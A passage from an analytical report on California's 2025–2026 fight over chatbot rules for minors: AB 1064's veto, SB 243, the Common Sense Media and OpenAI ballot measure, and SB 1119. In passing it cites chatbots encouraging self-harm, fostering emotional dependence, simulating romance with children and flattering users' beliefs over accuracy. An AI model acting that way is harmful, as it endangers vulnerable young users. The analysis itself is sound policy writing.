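| Common Sense Media | More than $94,000 |
| Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | $40,000 |

These sums also cover other bills and omit the final weeks before the vote. Bauer-Kahan said that social media companies spent more than $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. The Daily Journal couldn't verify her figure, but its article *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* found that Google spent more than $3 million and Meta nearly $5 million on lobbying in Sacramento during 2025. Both companies increased their spending sharply in the second half of the year and listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on. Nobody has published a total for AB 1064 alone, but the industry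 had far more money to spend than Common Sense Media.

### Free speech

Industry groups also argued the bill was unconstitutional. CCIA (2025) said it would interfere with minors' First Amendment right to receive information, and compared it to the 2005 video game law that Common Sense Media had backed and the Supreme Court later struck down.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had answered a similar objection in April. It argued that the bill targeted harmful conduct, such as unlicensed therapy, and that courts allow more regulation of speech to children than of speech to adults. This answer is fairly good for therapy but weaker for the later rule against validating a user's beliefs, because a court could apply that rule only by examining what the chatbot had said and whether it was true.

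The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital civil liberties group, raised its First Amendment objection to SB 243. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2025) recorded the group's opposition in April, when the bill would still have required companies to stop chatbots from encouraging heavier use. The committee acknowledged that the bill's restrictions and required disclosures raised free speech questions.

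### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025. He supported its aim but wrote that its restrictions were so broad that they "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI. He argued that teenagers need to learn to use AI safely and to recognise bias and misinformation in its output, which they can't do if the law keeps them from using it.

Bauer-Kahan replied in Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) that the bill would still have allowed educational tools and other safe uses. The sponsors' fact sheet, *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids*, likewise described the bill as restricting companion chatbots that lacked safeguards for minors.

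The bill's text supports Bauer-Kahan on simple educational tools. A maths tutor that doesn't ask about a pupil's emotions falls outside the definition, even if it remembers which problems the pupil got wrong. A tool must have all three features to fit the definition, a requirement that Adam Kovacevich, who runs the Chamber of Progress, overlooked when he claimed that it would be hard to find an AI tool that didn't fit.

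Newsom has the better argument on general assistants such as ChatGPT. Many teenagers use these for schoolwork, and according to the bill's findings, companion features regularly appear in them. None of the bill's exclusions mentions education. If an assistant met the bill's definition, its maker would have had to rule out every foreseeable instance of six broad kinds of harm or face a large penalty. Some companies might well have blocked minors instead.

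The rule against putting validation ahead of factual accuracy would have caused particular trouble. CCIA asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa Claus is real. A chatbot that plays along puts the child's belief ahead of accuracy, and the bill had no exception for kindness or age. Some critics went further and wrongly told Axios that the bill would have required chatbots to be factually accurate. A chatbot can make a factual error without putting a user's beliefs ahead of accuracy.

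Newsom was right that AB 1064 reached well beyond apps sold as friends or partners, but a total ban was only one possible result. Companies could have offered teenagers a plainer assistant, without memory or unprompted emotional questions, an option Newsom didn't consider in his message. An amendment that explicitly exempted such products, or that required a high standard of safety instead of near-perfection, would have addressed much of his objection.

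In May, Common Sense Media (2025) said that the bill "would ban AI companions for minors", but by September it was stressing that companies could offer companions with safeguards. The May statement suggests that the group, which sponsored the bill, would have been content with a ban on companions, which it also recommends to parents. The statement doesn't prove Newsom's point, because it concerned an earlier version of the bill and covered companions rather than all chatbots.

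In *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), Common Sense Media blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar pressure campaign. Newsom's reasoning resembled the industry's, as *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* (Lima-Strong, 2025) pointed out. The resemblance doesn't show that lobbying changed his mind, because the objection had a basis in the bill's text and he could have reached it on his own.

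### SB 243 and the other bills signed that day

Hours before announcing the veto, Newsom signed SB 243, by state Senator Steve Padilla. It defines a companion chatbot as one that gives humanlike responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. This definition is in some ways wider than AB 1064's, since the chatbot doesn't have to ask unprompted emotional questions, but SB 243 imposes much lighter duties.

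The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies to tell users that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Companies must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027, they must send the state's Office of Suicide Prevention an annual report that includes the number of these referrals. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

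If a company knows that a user is a minor, SB 243 also requires it to disclose that the user is talking to AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. Newsom wrote in his veto message that SB 243 requires companies to prevent sexually explicit material, but the law covers only sexually explicit images and statements that directly tell a minor to engage in sexual conduct. It might not cover a written erotic roleplay, which AB 1064 would have covered.

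The homework chatbot from the earlier example could stay on the market under SB 243. Its maker would need a crisis protocol, but the law doesn't require the protocol to work every time. A family could still sue after an injury and argue that the company had failed to maintain a proper protocol.

Common Sense Media at first supported SB 243, then withdrew its support days before the final vote. The April version required regular outside audits, barred companies from offering rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep users hooked, and required reminders for users of all ages. Amendments had by then removed the audits and the rule on rewards, limited the reminders to known minors, and exempted some video game bots and smart speakers. Two people told Lima-Strong that Newsom's office had consulted on the latest changes. CCIA and the Chamber of Progress came to prefer SB 243 to AB 1064, while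 TechNet and the American Innovators Network still objected to both.

James Steyer, Common Sense Media's founder, called the signed law "basically a Nothing Burger". That is too harsh, since the law requires crisis referrals and lets injured users sue. His group's complaint about the amendments is stronger, because without audits the public has to rely largely on what companies report about themselves. Padilla argued in his defence that a bill protects nobody unless it becomes law. He and Bauer-Kahan had supported each other's bills and hoped Newsom would sign both.

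Common Sense Media counted two other bills signed that day as victories. AB 56, which it sponsored with Bonta, requires warning labels on social media platforms. AB 1043, which it supported but didn't sponsor, sets up a system for signalling a user's age to apps and online services, according to *In Victory for Kids and Families, Newsom Signs Online Safety Protections into Law* (Common Sense Media, 2025). AB 1043 may also make SB 243 more effective, since a company that receives a signal that a user is 15 will find it harder to claim it didn't know the user was a minor.

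Common Sense Media promised to strengthen AB 1064 and bring it back in 2026. Both houses had passed the bill by more than the two-thirds majority needed to override a veto, but FastDemocracy's *Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act* lists no override vote. The Assembly struck the bill from its file on 22 January 2026. The group next turned to a ballot initiative, and Padilla returned to children's safety in 2026 with a new chatbot bill, SB 1119.

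## The ballot measure with OpenAI and the laws of 2026

A California governor can't veto an initiative that voters pass, so Common Sense Media could bypass Newsom with one. James Steyer filed an initiative on 22 October 2025, nine days after the veto, according to Ballotpedia's *California Prohibit Certain Uses of Artificial Intelligence by Minors and Smartphone Use*. It needed 546,651 valid signatures to go before voters in November 2026.

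In January, Steyer said that ideally legislators would fast-track similar rules so that a ballot vote wouldn't be needed, which would save his group a lot of money, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure*. The initiative was therefore also a way to put pressure on the legislature.

### Two rival initiatives

Steyer's first draft, the California Kids AI Safety Act, went well beyond the bill Newsom had vetoed. It brought back risk levels, audits and limits on emotion detection, all of which legislators had cut from AB 1064. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-025* (2025), an official review of the draft's contents and cost, describes these main parts:

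- a ban on offering minors AI products that pose an "unacceptable risk", including companion chatbots capable of encouraging harmful behaviour
- state rules for classifying and auditing other AI products that children use
- a right for children who suffered actual harm, or their parents, to sue AI and social media companies
- a ban on pupils using phones and other internet-enabled devices during instructional time

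Families who won in court could have received three times their actual damages or $5,000 per violation (up to $1 million per child), whichever was greater. The draft did little to answer Newsom's objection to AB 1064. He had feared that companies would restrict use by under-18s, and the analysts noted that some could respond that way.

OpenAI filed a rival initiative on 5 December. KFI AM 640's *OpenAI Proposes AI Safety Ballot Measure in California* (2025) gives its title as the AI Companion Chatbot Safety Act. According to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*, it would have required chatbots to tell minors they were talking to AI. Companies would also have had to keep a protocol against suicide content and report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Companies already had these duties under SB 243.

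OpenAI's initiative repeated existing law, so passing it would have changed little on its own. But under the terms of each initiative, if voters approved both, only the one with more votes would take effect, CalMatters reported. A parent who voted for both could therefore have helped OpenAI's initiative block Steyer's. Critics called OpenAI's filing manipulative, and it's hard to see what the company stood to gain from it other than blocking Steyer's initiative.

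### The Parents & Kids Safe AI Act

On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media and OpenAI announced that they had merged their initiatives. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the new measure and welcomed OpenAI's "full support", but the announcement included no dollar figure. Formally, the measure was an amendment to OpenAI's initiative, and its proponent was the lawyer who had filed that initiative for the company. OpenAI's Chris Lehane told reporters that Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. OpenAI needed some of that credibility because it was facing several lawsuits over suicides and delusions.

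The full text of the measure is in the California Attorney General's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026). It would have covered nearly any general-purpose chatbot open to the public, whether or not people use it as a companion. Companies would have had to estimate users' ages or rely on an age signal from the device or app store, and apply protective settings when they couldn't determine an age. Parents would have been able to set time limits, turn off a chatbot's memory, keep their child's data out of AI training and block access for children under 13.

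If a child's account was linked to a parent's, the company would also have had to alert the parent to a material risk of severe harm, unless it had a reasonable basis to believe that doing so was not in the child's best interest. The measure would have banned adverts based on tracking children across other websites and services, and the sale of children's data without parental consent. Independent auditors would have checked each company every year and reported to the state's attorney general.

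The limits on emotional dependence and romance were weaker than the announcement suggested. Common Sense Media said the measure would prevent chatbots from "simulating romantic relationships" with minors. But the text covers romantic roleplay only if it involves sexually explicit content, tells the child to engage in sexual conduct, or materially interferes with real relationships. A chatbot could have acted as a 13-year-old's girlfriend if it avoided all three. The text also lists expressions of romance and dependence as examples of statements that might make a child believe the chatbot is human, so a company could have argued that a chatbot complied if it kept saying it was AI.

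Common Sense Media's largest concession was dropping its first draft's ban on offering minors companion chatbots capable of the listed harms. The merged measure allowed companies to offer them after taking reasonable steps to reduce the risks. The group also gave up the school device ban and the new right to sue, and the maximum penalty fell from $25,000 per violation to $1,000, or $10,000 for wilful misconduct or false information.

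Families could still have sued under SB 243 for breaches of its existing duties, and individually under other state laws. But only the attorney general could have enforced the new duties on age assurance, parental controls and audits.

### The critics' case

Eight advocates from child safety, consumer and technology groups set out their objections in a letter to legislators on 4 February. The first signatory was John Bennett, director of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED). Bennett, Haworth and colleagues (2026) objected most strongly to the definition of severe harm as "significant physical injury" due to suicide, attempted suicide, self-harm or threats of violence. This definition would exclude a teenager who became severely depressed or delusional after months with a chatbot but was not physically injured.

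This is a serious flaw because the risk assessments and most of the safeguards depended on that definition. The measure had separate rules on emotional dependence and on content about eating disorders, but a company could have completed its main safety assessment without considering whether its chatbot made children depressed.

The critics were also right that enforcement was weak. A penalty of $1,000 is small for a large AI company unless a court counts each affected child as a separate violation, and the measure didn't specify how to count. Some of their other objections go further than the text supports:

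- They wrote that a company would have to alert parents only if it was certain a child would suffer severe harm. The text requires an alert when there is a "material risk" of such harm.
- They wrote that the public could not see the audit reports. The full reports would have been confidential, but the text also requires the state to publish high-level summaries.
- They suggested that the measure would block class actions over harm to children under any law. The text preserves individual lawsuits and leaves out class actions, so a court might have read it that way, but it contains no outright ban.

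As filed, the measure amends the Business and Professions Code, which is ordinary state law, and its official title includes the term "initiative statute". CalMatters wrongly reported that it would amend the state constitution, and KQED repeated this. CalMatters also gave the signature requirement as 874,641, the number for a constitutional amendment. Padilla made the same mistake about the constitution. Padilla called the measure a significant breakthrough but objected that putting it in the constitution would make the law unnecessarily hard to update.

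Padilla's practical concern was still valid. Legislators could have changed the measure only by a two-thirds vote in both houses, and only in ways consistent with its purposes. Ballotpedia News' *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* explains that changes to a California initiative need voters' approval by default, so the two-thirds rule was more flexible. But legislators can amend a normal bill by a simple majority. Bennett argued that legislators needed to be able to respond within a year or two if new harms appeared, according to LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*.

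Bennett also complained that Steyer had negotiated with OpenAI without including groups that had campaigned alongside Common Sense Media for stronger laws. In his view, advocates normally start with a very strong proposal and use it to bargain with the legislature. Steyer had such a proposal in October and conceded much of it before legislators had taken it up.

### Steyer's defence and the end of the measure

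Steyer defended the merger as strategy. He said that competing measures would confuse voters and that he would use any political route that got protections into law. Common Sense Media did not directly address the points in the February letter. It told KQED that the measure would be the strongest youth AI safety law in the country, whether voters or legislators passed it.

His case is stronger if the alternative was the existing law, SB 243, which had no audits, parental controls or advertising rules. A measure with OpenAI's support also had a better chance of passing than one that OpenAI was paying to defeat. But the measure was weaker than AB 1064 on the points Common Sense Media had fought hardest for: keeping unsafe companions away from minors and letting injured families sue.

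The partners dropped the campaign within weeks. On 12 February, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) and the AI policy group Encode welcomed OpenAI's decision not to pursue the "ill-conceived" initiative. They said they would also oppose any bill that mirrored it, because industry should not write its own rules on protecting children.

OpenAI had put the measure on hold but had not withdrawn it. In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) joined a coalition that asked the company to withdraw it. The coalition pointed out that at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations, and argued that a company with this record "does not get to write the rules".

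That overstates OpenAI's control, because the merged measure was far stricter than the one OpenAI had filed alone. But the company negotiated the terms in private with a single advocacy group, and the families suing it had no say. Legislative hearings at least let others object before the text is final.

### SB 1119

Padilla's new bill, SB 1119, adopted much of the measure's framework, including its risk assessments, parental controls and audits. Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who had a parallel bill in the Assembly, became its joint authors. In April, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2026) opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, but called it an important step in the right direction and said the subject belonged in the legislature.

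The Senate gave the bill final approval by 39 votes to 0 on 31 August, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Its short title is Adam's Law, in memory of Adam Raine. Most of its duties take effect on 1 July 2027.

*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which is broad enough to include general assistants. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, a company must assess the risks to children and take reasonable steps to reduce them. It must also publish a child safety policy. Unlike the ballot measure, the law counts severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm as well as physical harm. The Chamber's coalition objected that children differ too much in resilience for companies to apply this standard, but legislators kept it.

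By default, a child can use a company's companion chatbots for one hour at a time and two hours a day. Push notifications and memory between conversations are also off by default, although companies may turn on memory for 16- and 17-year-olds if they add effective safeguards. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The 15-year-old with the homework chatbot could keep using it, but she would have to stop after two hours a day unless a parent raised the limit. TechNet argued that such limits make little sense for a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. This criticism is reasonable, since the law counts time spent on schoolwork the same way as time spent confiding in a chatbot.

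Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, claiming to have emotions, or expressing or simulating romantic interest in a child. The rule on romantic interest has none of the ballot measure's conditions. The "reasonable measures" standard is the main difference from AB 1064, under which a single foreseeable type of failure could have made it unlawful to offer a chatbot to minors. The standard largely meets Newsom's objection to that bill.

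Under the rule on parental alerts, when a child's threat of self-harm is credible and imminent, the company must notify a parent whose account is linked, connect the child directly to a crisis helpline, or do both. The company can therefore choose the helpline and tell no parent, which makes the rule looser than some coverage suggested. CalMatters reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The company must notify a parent, if practicable, once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot.

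An earlier version of the bill was stricter in several ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes the June text, which required companies to alert a linked parent within 12 hours, required annual audits and allowed punitive damages. The final law drops the 12-hour deadline and punitive damages. It requires audits every two years, starting by 2029 for existing products, and exempts companies with annual revenue under $500 million until 2032. Legislators also strengthened the bill by adding a ban on simulated romance, which doesn't appear in the committee's summary of the June text.

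| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | Ballot measure (shelved) | SB 1119 (law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots covered | Those with memory, unprompted emotional questions and sustained personal dialogue | Nearly all general chatbots open to the public | Those that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship |
| Main restriction for minors | No access if the chatbot could foreseeably encourage self-harm or cause other listed harms | Reasonable steps against severe physical harm, some harmful content and some romantic roleplay | Reasonable measures against listed harms and all simulated romance, plus default time limits |
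| Who can enforce | Attorney general, and children who suffer actual harm | Attorney general only, for the new duties | Public prosecutors, and children who suffer actual harm |
| Maximum penalty | $25,000 per violation | $10,000 per violation | $15,000 per affected child for each violation |

SB 1119 is stronger than the ballot measure on most points that its critics raised, and legislators can amend it by a simple majority. But the measure would have required annual audits and default alerts to linked parents. The new law also appears to end SB 243's special duties towards known minors, such as break reminders every three hours, six months before its own duties begin. It deletes the old duties without setting a later date for the deletion, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January. SB 243's crisis protocol, which covers users of all ages, stays in force.

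OpenAI supported SB 1119 in a letter to Newsom on 28 August, writing that the bill built on the company's own products and its leadership on the ballot measure (OpenAI, 2026). It accepted a law that, unlike the ballot measure, lets families sue over the new duties. It also described memory as integral to a safe experience for teenagers, and wrote that "continued study" during implementation would provide opportunities to improve key provisions. OpenAI will probably seek changes to the rule that turns memory, a feature it promotes, off by default for children under 16.

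### Common Sense Media's role in the new laws

Common Sense Media supported SB 1119 but did not sponsor it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the bill "author-sponsored", meaning that no outside group proposed it, and lists Common Sense Media among its supporters. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1119* (2026) also lists the bill's author as its source. The group's main contribution was indirect. The committee states that SB 1119 builds on the framework in the initiative, which Common Sense Media says it wrote. CITED and other critics of the initiative also supported the bill.

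The group had a more direct role in AB 1709, which Newsom signed on the same day. It co-sponsored the law, which bars online platforms from offering addictive features to users under 16 (Common Sense Media, 2026). Lecher reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation had urged a veto, arguing that the law defined these features so broadly that it would effectively ban under-16s from social media. Newsom had vetoed AB 1064 over a very similar concern.

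### Lobbying beyond California

Common Sense Media set out what it wanted from national and state lawmakers in September 2025, while AB 1064 was on Newsom's desk. Torney made four recommendations to the Senate subcommittee:

- Companies should introduce robust age assurance and limit minors' access to AI companions, including chats about mental health or emotional support.
- Congress should make companies liable when their AI systems harm children.
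- Companies should have to test their products for safety and report failures openly.
- Congress should not interfere with states' right to make their own AI policies.

Four months later, the group backed a ballot measure that fell well short of the first two. It would have let minors keep using companions and given families no new right to sue. SB 1119 comes closer because it makes companies liable to children they harm. But it still allows teenagers to turn to a chatbot for emotional support if the company takes reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging them to rely on it.

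The fourth recommendation protects the group's work in the states. If Congress overrode state AI laws, it could eliminate the rules Common Sense Media had helped win in California or replace them with weaker ones.

New York's legislature passed a chatbot bill in 2026 that builds on AB 1064's language, according to the California committee. Two of the groups that wanted SB 1119 strengthened asked Padilla to borrow from the New York bill.

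When Lehane announced the ballot measure, he said OpenAI hoped it would become a model for other states. In June 2026, Senators John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill much like it, the SAFE KIDS Act. The bill would require risk assessments, annual independent audits and alerts to parents, and would ban chatbots from fostering unhealthy emotional dependence in children, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). The senators may not have worked from the California text, since many chatbot proposals shared these features by then. Their bill would go further than the ballot measure on advertising by banning all adverts to child users.
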